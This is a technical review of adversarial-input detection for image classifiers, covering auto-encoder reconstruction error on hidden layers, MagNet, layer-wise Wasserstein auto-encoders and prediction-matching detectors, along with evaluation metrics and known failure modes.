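# Auto-encoders, bottleneck layers and noise injection in the detection of adversarial inputs

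## Adversarial inputs, hidden layers and how a detector is judged

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. In the best-known cases, changes to a photograph's pixels that are too faint for a person to notice make an image classifier mislabel it, often with high confidence. Some researchers retrain the model to classify altered inputs correctly. Others leave the model unchanged and add a detector, a separate component that scores each input and rejects the suspicious ones. Many detectors use the numbers that the model computes internally. A few first transform those numbers by compressing and rebuilding them with an auto-encoder, passing them through a narrow layer (a bottleneck), or adding random noise. SFAD (Selective and Feature based Adversarial Detection), a detector from 2021, does all three.

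The problem is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces it to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. It credits two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, with independently showing in 2013 how to compute such alterations for neural networks. Szegedy's group coined the usual term, "adversarial example".

### The attack

Let $f(x)$ be the class that a model predicts for an input $x$ which it classifies correctly. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

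$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps the size of the change, and the double bars stand for a measure of that size. Three measures are common. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, $L_2$ is the straight-line length of the whole change, and $L_0$ is the number of values changed. A typical $L_\infty$ budget is 8/255, so each colour value can change by at most 8 on the usual 0–255 scale. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a class the attacker chose.

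The definition fits research attacks on images better than it fits some attacks seen in practice. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial inputs among 4,600 that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Distance is harder to define for text, since a small edit can change the meaning and a large one can preserve it.

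The same few attacks appear in nearly every table of results. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes which direction each pixel should move to increase the model's error, then moves every pixel that way by the full budget in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps from a random starting point and pulls the result back inside the budget after each one. DeepFool treats the model as linear near the input and moves the input towards the closest boundary between classes, so its changes tend to be very small. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small change that makes the model choose the wrong class. Its high-confidence variant requires the wrong class to score higher than the others by a wide margin, and researchers use it mainly to get past detectors. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, runs several attacks that need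 no hand-tuning, so a defence cannot look strong merely because someone chose poor settings.

These attacks differ considerably in strength. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 89% of clean test images correctly. FGSM with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8 steps cut that to 14%, and PGD with the same budget to under 1%.

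### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the target model's architecture and weights, so can compute its gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, or build a substitute model and hope that an alteration that fools the substitute also fools the original. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance the training data but not the architecture.

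Attackers also differ in what they know about the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker may know the target model completely but does not know that a detector exists. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector too and tries to fool both. Terminology varies across papers. In their review, Aldahdooh and colleagues reserve "limited knowledge" for an attacker who knows the type of detector but not its details, whereas Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use the phrase for the zero-knowledge attacker.

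The term "white-box" causes worse confusion. NIST uses it to mean that the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its defences. But Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), who introduced SFAD in *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection*, report "white-box" results for an attacker who does not know about the detector. They left adaptive attacks to future work and instead tested the high-confidence attack, which is a harder test than plain Carlini-Wagner but does not target SFAD. Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, consider results of this kind too optimistic. Detection rates usually fall, often steeply, once the attacker takes the detector into account.

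### The network as a chain of layers

A neural network computes its answer in stages. Write $z_0 = x$ for the input. Each layer $h_l$ takes the numbers from the layer before and produces new ones:

$$z_l = h_l(z_{l-1}), \qquad l = 1, 2, \dots$$

The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Everything computed between the input and the logits is a hidden-layer output. In the CIFAR-10 classifier that SFAD protects, an image enters as 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Convolutional layers turn these into maps of local features, the last hidden layer reduces the maps to 512 numbers, and the output layer produces ten logits.

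### What a detector adds

A detector attached to such a network consists of a scoring rule $s(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$. It flags the input if $s(x) > \tau$ and otherwise accepts the target model's prediction. Some detectors equivalently score normality and flag low values. The target model's weights usually stay unchanged, so an operator can add a detector to a model already in use.

Some detectors train only on benign inputs and score how far a new input departs from what is usual among them. Others also train on adversarial inputs and learn to tell the two apart. An early detector of the second kind, by Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues, is a small network attached to the hidden layers of the target model. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that the best place to attach it depended on the attack, and that no single detector worked against every attack.

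Yun and colleagues measured how much a detector's performance depends on whether its training included the attack being tested. They tested LID, a detector that uses the position of a hidden-layer output relative to its neighbours, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When its training included PGD attacks, LID scored 98 at separating PGD inputs from benign ones, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. When it was trained only on other attacks, it scored 53. On CIFAR-10 the gap was much smaller, 68 against 61, but LID did poorly in both cases. Detectors trained only on benign data have no such gap, but they can still miss an attack whose hidden-layer outputs look normal, and they can flag a benign input just because it is unusual.

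### Counting hits and false alarms

The threshold normally comes from benign data. The operator picks a tolerable false-positive rate, the share of benign inputs that the detector flags, and sets $\tau$ so that only this share of a held-out benign sample scores higher. Yun and colleagues sort $n$ benign scores and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ for a target rate $\alpha$. With 999 scores and a target of 5%, that is the 950th smallest. This rule meets the target on average as long as future benign inputs resemble the sample. In their check with 5,000 scores for calibration and 5,000 for testing, the actual rate was 5.58%. SFAD uses a rate of 10%, following Sotgiu and colleagues, so its detection rates are not directly comparable with those measured at 5%. The practical effect of a given false-positive rate depends on how rare attacks are.

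The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags. Here one has to ask which inputs are in the denominator, because an attack does not always work. Suppose a test uses 1,000 benign images and 1,000 attacked ones, and the attack misleads the target model on only 600 of the latter:

| Input | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Attacked, model misled | 420 | 180 | 600 |
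| Attacked, model still correct | 60 | 340 | 400 |

The false-positive rate is 100/1,000, or 10%. The detection rate among successful attacks is 420/600, or 70%. Some papers report a "total accuracy" that counts an attacked input as a success if the detector flagged it or the model classified it correctly. In this example that gives (420 + 60 + 340)/1,000, or 82%, but a detector that flagged nothing would score 40%, because the model classified 400 of the 1,000 attacked inputs correctly.

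Aldahdooh and colleagues report their main results for SFAD as total accuracy. Against the faintest FGSM setting on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the total is 99.96%, of which 77 percentage points come from inputs that the detector passed and the model classified correctly. For the high-confidence attack on CIFAR-10, the total is 56%, but the detection rate on successful attacks is 40%. For PGD on CIFAR-10, both measures are 65%, because PGD almost always misleads the model. Total accuracy is useful to an operator because it measures how often the whole system avoids an undetected error, and Sotgiu and colleagues use it for that reason. But it is a poor guide to the detector's own contribution, especially when the attack is weak.

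Both rates change with the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. If three benign inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two adversarial inputs score 3 and 5, the adversarial input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Random guessing gives 50%. A value below 50% means adversarial inputs tend to look more normal to the detector than benign ones. An attacker can cause this by targeting the detector's score.

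A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still be useless at any threshold an operator would accept. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked their own detector with a Carlini-Wagner-style method on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The AUROC was 72%, well above chance. With the threshold set at 5% false positives, the detector caught 2.4% of the attacks, fewer than flagging 5% of inputs at random would catch. The adversarial inputs scored above most benign ones but almost never above the threshold, which only the top 5% of benign inputs exceed.

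### Why look at hidden layers, and why transform them

An adversarial alteration to the input is tiny by design, so a detector that looks at pixels has to find a faint pattern among the ordinary variety of photographs. At the last hidden layer, a successful attack must have moved the output into the region of the wrong class, because the final layer assigns a class according to where that output lies. A strong attack moves it well inside that region, where Sotgiu and colleagues warn that adversarial inputs become indistinguishable from ordinary members of the class. In their experiments, the rejection rate rose at first as the permitted alteration grew, because slightly altered inputs landed far from any class. It then fell as larger changes carried the inputs into the middle of the wrong class. They therefore designed their detector to read three layers instead of one.

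The alteration grows unevenly between the input and the output. Yun and colleagues compared each clean input with a changed version of itself at every hidden layer. They measured the squared distance between the two outputs, divided by the number of values in the layer, and calculated how much it increased from one layer to the next. They used harmless changes such as cropping, flipping or random noise to set an upper bound on normal growth at each step. Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, only 3.6% of harmlessly changed inputs exceeded the bound at any step, compared with 87.5% of attacked inputs. On average, a single step accounted for 70% of the total growth in the attacked inputs. This is good evidence that the hidden layers contain a trace of the attack that a detector could use, at least for the four standard attacks they tried.

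Studies disagree about which hidden layers show the trace of an adversarial input most clearly. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) found the deepest hidden layers the most informative. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) located the vulnerability in the early layers, where adversarial inputs already produce feature patterns unlike those of benign ones. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), a comparison on CIFAR-10, five of six detectors did best with the last hidden layer alone, ahead of all hidden layers concatenated. That layer reached an average AUROC of 92% when the best detector was chosen for each of 16 attacks. An older method that models several layers separately scored higher, but it had the advantage of being fitted to each attack. How a detector combines layers seems to matter at least as much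 as which layers it uses.

Yun and colleagues could measure growth because they had the clean original of every attacked input. A deployed detector has only the input it receives, so it needs a substitute for the original. An auto-encoder trained on benign hidden-layer outputs can provide one because it reconstructs whatever it receives to resemble benign data. The difference between the hidden-layer output and its reconstruction then serves as a score. The argument for bottlenecks and noise is less precise. Aldahdooh and colleagues argue that a detector which reads raw hidden-layer outputs is in effect a second copy of the target model's own classifier and is likely to share its mistakes. They process the outputs first, hoping that what remains will be more distinctive of benign inputs and harder for an attacker to imitate.

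## Reconstruction error of auto-encoders trained on hidden layers

An auto-encoder is a neural network in two parts. Its encoder $E$ compresses an input of $d$ numbers into a code of $n$ numbers, and its decoder $D$ turns the code back into $d$ numbers. Training adjusts both parts to make the total squared error over a set of data $X$ as small as possible:

$$\sum_{x \in X} \| x - D(E(x)) \|^2 .$$

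If the code were as large as the input, the network could reach zero error by copying the input. Designers therefore usually make the code size $n$ much smaller than the input size $d$, which forces the network to exploit regularities in the training data. They can also discourage copying by adding noise during training or by penalising some codes. Training needs no class labels or adversarial inputs.

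In a detector that reads hidden layers, the hidden-layer output $z_l$ takes the place of $x$. The designer runs benign inputs through the target model, records what layer $l$ produces, and trains an encoder $E_l$ and a decoder $D_l$ on those records. The score of a new input at that layer is its reconstruction error,

$$r_l(x) = \| z_l - D_l(E_l(z_l)) \|^2 .$$

### Why altered data should rebuild badly

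The usual argument starts from the manifold hypothesis. Most combinations of 3,072 pixel values look like static, and photographs occupy only a thin region of the possibilities, called the data manifold. An auto-encoder trained only on benign data tends to produce outputs on or near this manifold, whatever the input. If it maps every input to the nearest point on the manifold, the reconstruction error is the squared distance from the input to the manifold.

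For example, suppose each point has two coordinates and all benign points lie on the line $y = x$. The encoder can store the average of the two coordinates and the decoder can output that average twice, so the auto-encoder projects every point onto the line. The benign point (1, 1) comes back unchanged. An attacker who moves it by (0.1, −0.1) gets (1.1, 0.9), which the auto-encoder rebuilds as (1, 1), with a squared error of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. An attacker who moves it the same distance by (0.1, 0.1) gets (1.1, 1.1), and the error is 0 because this point is on the line.

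If a layer of the target model stretches the off-line direction fivefold, the point (1.1, 0.9) becomes (1.5, 0.5), and its error rises from 0.02 to 0.5. This increase is the argument for reading hidden layers instead of pixels, but it is incomplete, because the layer also stretches the small scatter of real benign points around the line. A benign point that is off by (0.02, −0.02) has an error of 0.0008 before the layer and 0.02 after it. The attacked point's error is 25 times as large in both places, so the stretching has not made the attack easier to distinguish. A deeper layer helps only if the network stretches the attack more than it stretches ordinary scatter. There is some reason to expect this, because attack algorithms search for the directions in which the model's output changes most, and random variation mostly misses those directions. Yun and colleagues found that harmless changes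 grew far less than attacks on the way through a network, which fits this account.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether real attacks leave the manifold. They built a dataset by applying random shifts, rotations, shears and changes of scale to the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. Because they knew how the images were generated, they could compute the nearest legitimate image to any attacked one. For PGD attacks, this was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the image away from the manifold at nearly a right angle, like the move by (0.1, −0.1) in the example. They found the same on a set of handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

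The result is not very surprising, because in a space of 784 pixels, a random direction has only about 1% of its squared length along a ten-dimensional surface. An attack that isn't constrained to the manifold will therefore usually leave it. The experiment used small greyscale images and a large perturbation budget (0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1). It examined only the images themselves, so it supports the argument for inputs but doesn't test it for hidden layers.

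### MagNet

The best-known early detector of this kind, *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), used the reconstruction error of input images rather than of hidden layers. Meng and Chen trained auto-encoders on benign images and flagged any image whose error exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold on held-out benign images, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% for handwritten digits and 0.5% for CIFAR-10. For the digits they used two detectors together, one based on the sum of absolute pixel errors and the other on Euclidean distance, which gives more weight to large errors.

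The CIFAR-10 auto-encoder had only three convolutional layers, with no pooling between them to shrink the image. Keeping it from simply copying its input therefore depended more on training it to remove a small amount of random noise than on a narrow code.

Reconstruction error misses attacks that change the image very little. For those, MagNet had another detector, which used the target model. It fed both the image and its reconstruction to the model and compared the two sets of class probabilities, $P$ and $Q$. The idea is that rebuilding a benign image hardly affects the prediction, whereas rebuilding an adversarial one removes part of the alteration and may change the prediction a great deal. The measure of change was the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

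$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12 \sum_i Q_i \log \frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M = \tfrac12 (P + Q).$$

With two classes, a shift from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.85, 0.15) gives about 0.003, and a reversal to (0.1, 0.9) gives about 0.37. In practice the measure was often close to zero because, when one logit is far above the rest, the model assigns that class a probability of almost exactly 1 both before and after. Meng and Chen therefore divided the logits by 10 or 40 before computing probabilities. Logits of 30 and 10 normally give the leading class a probability indistinguishable from 1, but after division by 10 they give it 88%, so a change can show up in the measure.

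When an image passed every detector, MagNet sent the classifier the image's reconstruction instead of the original, a step that Meng and Chen called reforming. On CIFAR-10, low-confidence Carlini-Wagner attacks made small changes that reforming usually undid. High-confidence attacks made changes that were too large to undo but large enough to detect. At intermediate confidence, detection and reforming both worked less well, and overall accuracy dipped.

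Two things limit what Meng and Chen's 2017 paper can show about the manifold argument. It defines an adversarial input as one that the natural process behind the data would practically never produce, which excludes alterations that stay on the manifold. Meng and Chen also acknowledged that their results might reflect weak attacks, and they had already found that MagNet failed against an attacker who knew its parameters.

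### One auto-encoder per block

Three years later, Bartosz Wójcik and colleagues applied the idea to hidden layers in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*. They protected two kinds of image classifier, ResNet-34 and a 100-layer DenseNet. Both consist of a few large blocks of layers, and the method places an auto-encoder at the end of each block.

Each encoder has three convolutional layers, which halve the width and height of the feature maps at every step, followed by a layer that outputs a code of 64 numbers. The decoder mirrors it. Wójcik and colleagues used Wasserstein auto-encoders, whose training has an extra term. In outline it minimises

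$$\sum_i \| z_i - D(E(z_i)) \|^2 + \lambda \cdot \text{(distance between the codes and a Gaussian distribution)} .$$

The extra term pushes the overall distribution of benign data's codes towards a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. A code's distance from zero, called the latent norm, $\| E_l(z_l) \|$, then indicates how unusual the code is.

For a new input, the detector computes the reconstruction error and the latent norm at every auto-encoder, so four auto-encoders give eight numbers. In the line example, the point (1.1, 1.1) had zero error, but its code is slightly larger than that of (1, 1), and a point such as (5, 5) would have a code far outside the usual range. The latent norm can therefore detect moves along the manifold that end where benign data is rare.

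A final classifier turns the eight numbers into a decision. The classifier is an isolation forest if the defender has no examples of attacks. An isolation forest repeatedly splits benign data at random values of random features, and it treats a point as unusual if only a few splits are needed to separate it from all the others. The classifier is a support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between two labelled groups, if the defender has examples of the attack. The support vector machine can also use the full code of 64 numbers from each layer instead of the two summaries.

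Wójcik and colleagues tested five attacks. Four are FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD. The fifth, the basic iterative method (BIM), takes small steps like PGD but starts from the clean image. Their adversarial class contained only attacks that had misled the target model. Their benign class contained clean images and copies with random noise, all of which the model had classified correctly. The AUROC figures for ResNet on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

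| Attack | Error and latent norm, no attack data | Error and latent norm, with attack data | Full codes, with attack data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.24 | 100.00 | 99.98 |
| BIM | 94.93 | 99.91 | 99.61 |
| DeepFool | 78.19 | 91.37 | 86.41 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 74.29 | 93.95 | 95.01 |
| PGD | 77.25 | 94.03 | 97.39 |

Attack data and the full codes together raised the Carlini-Wagner figure by about 21 points. The middle column shows that the support vector machine already reached 94% for Carlini-Wagner and PGD with the same eight numbers the isolation forest used, so the reconstruction errors and latent norms contained the necessary information. The isolation forest did worse because it had no indication of which unusual combinations to treat as attacks.

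Training on one attack did not carry over well to others. A detector trained on FGSM alone scored 88% on Carlini-Wagner inputs, better than with no attack data. But it scored 92% on BIM and 71% on DeepFool, both worse than the isolation forest trained without adversarial inputs. The supervised column is best read as the score when the defender has guessed the attack correctly.

Results also varied between target models. On DenseNet with CIFAR-10, the isolation forest reached 94% for PGD, compared with 77% on ResNet. It reached only 78% for FGSM, which had been the easiest attack to detect on ResNet. Scores for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner stayed between 60% and 70% on DenseNet for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. On house numbers, scores for these two attacks were between 84% and 90% across the two models. These were strong figures for 2020, and the supervised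 version beat the leading rival, which fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class at each layer, in 26 of 30 comparisons. All these results assume a zero-knowledge attacker.

### Does the attack leave the manifold inside the network?

One of the two hypotheses behind the design is that, as the attacker's budget grows, adversarial inputs move away from the manifold more than along it. If so, reconstruction error should be a better signal than the latent norm.

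Wójcik and colleagues followed individual images as they raised the budget to twice its usual size, and plotted each image's reconstruction error against its latent norm. In most settings the error grew more than the norm. When they ran the isolation forest on each measure alone, reconstruction error did better in 27 of the 30 combinations of attack, dataset and target model, often by a wide margin. For DeepFool on ResNet with CIFAR-10, it scored 83%, while the latent norm scored 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Using both measures in that case lowered the result to 78%.

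One of the three exceptions was a virtual tie, and the other two involved PGD, one of the most widely used attacks, on ResNet. The latent norm reached 75% on CIFAR-10, against 70% for reconstruction error, and 77% against 58% on CIFAR-100. For PGD on this target model, movement along the manifold was therefore the more useful signal on two of the three datasets. A plausible explanation, which the paper does not test, is that PGD keeps altering the input after the model's prediction has changed, and so drives the hidden-layer output deep into the region of the wrong class. The auto-encoder was also trained on that class, so it reconstructs such an output fairly well, but the code may be extreme. DeepFool, by contrast, stops just past the boundary between classes, where benign data are sparse.

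Oddly, giving PGD more steps against ResNet on CIFAR-10 made it easier to detect, even though the attack was stronger in the usual sense of raising the model's error further. This is a reason not to judge a detector only by the attacks that do the most damage to an undefended model.

The evidence also does not fully support the hypothesis. A higher AUROC shows that reconstruction error separates the two groups better, but not that the movement away from the manifold is larger, because the two measures have different units and different amounts of benign variation. The claim about detection is well supported for most attacks, but the evidence for the claim about geometry is mainly the plots.

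### Which layers separate best

The other hypothesis is that the departure from the manifold becomes more visible in deeper layers. The argument uses each layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. Wójcik and colleagues note that these constants exceed 1 in practice, and they assume that the constant of the whole network is close to the product of its layers' constants. For example, four layers that each stretch a change by a factor of 2 multiply its length by 16 and its squared length by 256.

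The product is an upper limit, however, and a change reaches it only if it points in the most stretched direction at every layer. The argument therefore allows a change to grow with depth but does not show that it does. Like the line example, it also does not distinguish an attack from benign variation.

Which layers were most useful depended on the attack. Wójcik and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, and measured how much it relied on each layer's two numbers. An early layer mattered most for FGSM, and the last blocks mattered most for the other attacks. The researchers suggest that a crude attack pushes the hidden-layer outputs off the manifold almost at once, while DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD keep them close to it for several layers, until the outputs have to diverge for the prediction to change. A defender who does not know which attack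 to expect therefore has good reason to keep auto-encoders at several depths. The experiments compared hidden layers only with each other, so they do not show how much better any of them is than the raw image.

The pattern can reverse when the attack does not come in through the input. Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, studied a network split between a small device, which computes the early layers, and a server, which computes the rest. Their attacker intercepts the hidden-layer output sent to the server and replaces it. The detector resembles the layer-wise method. It uses an auto-encoder for the layer at the split, and passes the reconstruction error and a shift in the code as features to a support vector machine trained only on benign data.

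With VGG19 as the target model and severe noise on the connection, the AUROC was 99% or more when the cut came at layer 12, 16 or 18, but 56% at layer 20. The layer 20 figure is unstable, since a slightly weaker attack there gave 85%. For AlexNet, the AUROC was also highest at the earliest cut (95%) and lowest at the deepest (57%), though it did not fall steadily between them. MobileNet did not follow this trend, with 82% at the earliest of three cuts and 98% at the middle one. The lack of any gain from depth in VGG19 and AlexNet makes sense, because an attacker who writes directly to layer 20 bypasses the first nineteen layers, which therefore cannot enlarge the alteration. Deeper outputs also carry more of the information that decides the class, which lets the attacker produce a more convincing forgery.

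### Attacks that stay on the manifold

The move by (0.1, 0.1) in the line example had zero reconstruction error, and real attacks can do the same. Stutz and colleagues made such attacks on purpose. They trained a decoder for each class and then altered the code instead of the pixels. With $f$ now standing for the classifier's full output and $L$ for its error on the true class $y$, they searched for

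$$\max_{\zeta} \; L\big(f(D(z + \zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \| \zeta \|_\infty \le \eta .$$

The decoder for the original class generated every candidate, so the candidates stayed close to that class's manifold. The results look like real variants of the original. One attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover. These inputs were much harder to find than standard adversarial ones, and Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary generalisation errors. Reconstruction error gives a detector no basis for flagging them, and one could argue that it should not flag them, since the images are normal and only the classifier's output is wrong.

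The same weakness is more serious in the hidden layers, because each layer's auto-encoder trains on benign outputs from all classes together. Sotgiu and colleagues warned that a strong attack can make the last block's output typical of the wrong class. The auto-encoder then reconstructs that output well, and the detector can catch the attack only if it left some trace at an earlier layer.

Yousefi and Debroy's attacker uses a version of this strategy. It trains its own auto-encoder on intercepted outputs, blends the code of a benign output with a code drawn from elsewhere in the distribution, and decodes the mixture. If the attacker's decoder were perfect, the forgery would be on the manifold. In their experiments, the forgeries misled the server but still had larger reconstruction errors than benign outputs.

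Yousefi and Debroy's basic detector caught 94.5% of the forgeries on a clean connection and flagged 0.4% of benign outputs. With bursts of interference, it caught about as many forgeries but flagged 30.1% of benign outputs. Interference also pushes benign data off the manifold, and a few badly wrong values are enough to raise the squared error sharply. They added two statistics that a handful of outliers barely affect, the median error per value and the typical deviation from that median. With VGG19 cut at layer 20 and moderate noise, this raised the AUROC for a strong attack from 44% to 82%. Under extreme noise, the AUROC was 47%, no better than chance.

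### Auto-encoders that rebuild unfamiliar data

The manifold argument also assumes that an auto-encoder has a high reconstruction error on data unlike its training set. The training objective does not require this, because it sums the error over benign data only and leaves the error elsewhere unconstrained. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) calls the resulting failure outlier reconstruction, in which an auto-encoder trained to reconstruct its training examples also learns to reconstruct anomalous ones. Ideally the error would rise wherever the training data become sparse, and the paper proposes training auto-encoders to learn the distribution of the data instead of only minimising the error.

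The line example already contains the problem. The point (100, 100) is nowhere near (1, 1), but it lies on the line and comes back perfectly. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that this holds for every well-trained linear auto-encoder. Such a network projects its input, written as a row $x$, onto a flat surface, $x \mapsto x V V^{\top}$, where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. Take any point on the surface, $a = c V^{\top}$. Since $V^{\top} V$ is the identity matrix,

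$$a V V^{\top} = c V^{\top} V V^{\top} = c V^{\top} = a ,$$

and the error is zero however large $c$ is. Practical auto-encoders are not linear, but many use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Far enough from the training data, no further unit switches on or off. The network then behaves like a linear one and can inherit the same blind spot. Units that level off at high and low values suffer less from this, but they can still leave gaps of low error between clusters of benign data.

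To check the effect on images, Bouman and Heskes trained an auto-encoder on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, using a code of only two numbers to rule out simple copying. They searched the plane of possible codes and decoded a point outside the area that the digits occupy. The decoded image resembled none of the three digits, yet its reconstruction error was 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed real digit.

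The size of that contrast is partly due to the method. The decoder produced the artificial image, so two numbers are enough to describe it, whereas real handwriting varies in ways that two numbers cannot capture. The comparison still shows that a strange image can get a lower score than any normal one, but not how often an attack would produce such an image by accident. Bouman and Heskes did not see the problem in every training run. It depended on the digits and the random starting weights, and sometimes appeared after one pass through the data and vanished after the next. They recommend searching a trained auto-encoder for these regions before relying on it.

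Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) found the failure with real images too, in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*. They used the same three digits, 4, 5 and 7, as benign data and a somewhat larger code. The auto-encoder rebuilt the digit 1 with a small error although its training set contained no 1s. They explain this geometrically. If benign data lie on either the horizontal or the vertical axis of a plane, a linear auto-encoder that preserves both axes must preserve every combination of them, which is the whole plane. It therefore rebuilds (1, 1) perfectly although no benign point is near it. A nonlinear network can in principle keep the two axes and drop the rest, but the squared-error objective does not require this. A 1 apparently falls among the combinations of strokes that a network needs to rebuild the benign digits.

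In another of their experiments, they trained a variational auto-encoder, which like the Wasserstein kind keeps its codes near a Gaussian distribution, on sharp photographs, and found that it reconstructed blurred ones better. The quality of reconstruction rose from 27.59 to 37.01 decibels under the strongest blur, which means that the squared error fell to about a ninth. Averaged over seven kinds of blur, the AUROC was 13%, so the score usually ranked blurred photographs as less anomalous than sharp ones. Blurring removes fine detail, which this auto-encoder could not reproduce. Reconstruction error thus measures how complicated an input is as well as how unfamiliar it is. An attacker can exploit this without any mathematics, and blurring was among the tricks in the phishing images that NIST describes.

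As a remedy, Yamaç and colleagues change what the auto-encoder practises. They add a known disturbance to a benign example $s$ to get $\tilde{s}$, and call the network's reconstruction of the disturbed version $\hat{s}$. With $d$ as a measure of distance and $\alpha$ as a setting, the added penalty is

$$d(\hat{s}, s) + \max\big(0,\; \alpha\, d(\tilde{s}, s) - d(\hat{s}, \tilde{s})\big) .$$

The left-hand term pulls the reconstruction towards the clean example, and the other pushes it away from the disturbed one, which penalises copying the disturbance. Across 16 tests with blur, noise, rain and underwater images, the average AUROC rose from 50% for a plain auto-encoder to 93%. Rain and underwater effects had not appeared in training, so the gain did not come only from training on the same disturbances. On the digits, the AUROC rose only from 89.3% to 89.7%, and reaching 92.9% took several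 further changes, including a second auto-encoder trained on the codes of the first.

Neither Bouman and Heskes nor Yamaç and colleagues attached their auto-encoders to a classifier's hidden layers or tested them on adversarial inputs, so how far the problem affects the layer-wise method is partly guesswork. The method's encoders use ReLU units, so the argument about distant points applies to them. The latent norm should catch many of those points, because a hidden-layer output far beyond the benign data will often have a code far from zero. The norm gives much less protection in the gaps between clusters, where both it and the reconstruction error can be low.

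## Other reconstruction targets and other ways to read the error

Squared error counts every pixel or hidden-layer value equally, whether or not it affects the target model's prediction. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (Vacanti and Van Looveren, 2020) argues that this makes it the wrong training goal for a detector. An attacker looks for a small change to the input that has a large effect on the target model's output. An auto-encoder that has learned to copy its input closely will copy most of that change too, so the error stays small and the rebuilt image may still fool the model.

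### Matching predictions instead of pixels

Vacanti and Van Looveren kept the auto-encoder but trained it to preserve the target model's prediction. Let $p(x)$ be the class probabilities that the target model gives for an input $x$, and let $\hat{x}$ be the reconstruction. Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two predictions,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(\hat{x})\big) = \sum_i p_i(x) \log \frac{p_i(x)}{p_i(\hat{x})} .$$

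The divergence is zero when the predictions before and after reconstruction are identical. With two classes, a shift from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.85, 0.15) gives a divergence of 0.011, and a reversal to (0.1, 0.9) gives 1.76. Training again needs only unlabelled benign inputs, and the same divergence is the detection score at test time. MagNet also compared predictions before and after reconstruction, but Meng and Chen trained its auto-encoders on squared error.

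The new objective does not require $\hat{x}$ to resemble $x$. On CIFAR-10 the reconstructions look like noise to a person, but the target model usually assigns them the right class. Vacanti and Van Looveren think the method works because $\hat{x}$ lies far from $x$, and the attacker's alteration, computed for the neighbourhood of $x$, has no particular effect there.

The training objective rewards the auto-encoder for preserving the target model's prediction, which for an adversarial input is the wrong class. The method detects attacks only because the auto-encoder, trained on benign inputs, fails to preserve the prediction on adversarial ones. Like squared-error detectors, it therefore relies on the auto-encoder performing poorly outside its training data.

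The detection results against a zero-knowledge attacker were good for 2020. The tests used Carlini-Wagner, FGSM and SLIDE, an iterative attack that at each step changes only the 20% of pixel values with the largest gradients. For Carlini-Wagner and SLIDE, the AUROC was 99.9% on handwritten digits and about 98% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-56 as the target model, it was 93% for Carlini-Wagner and 89% for SLIDE.

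Vacanti and Van Looveren compared the two objectives by measuring correction, which means classifying the reconstruction instead of the flagged input. The Carlini-Wagner attack cut the ResNet-56's accuracy from 93% to zero. Correction brought it back to 80% with the prediction-matching auto-encoder, but only to 17% with one trained on squared error. On handwritten digits, both auto-encoders brought accuracy back to about 99%.

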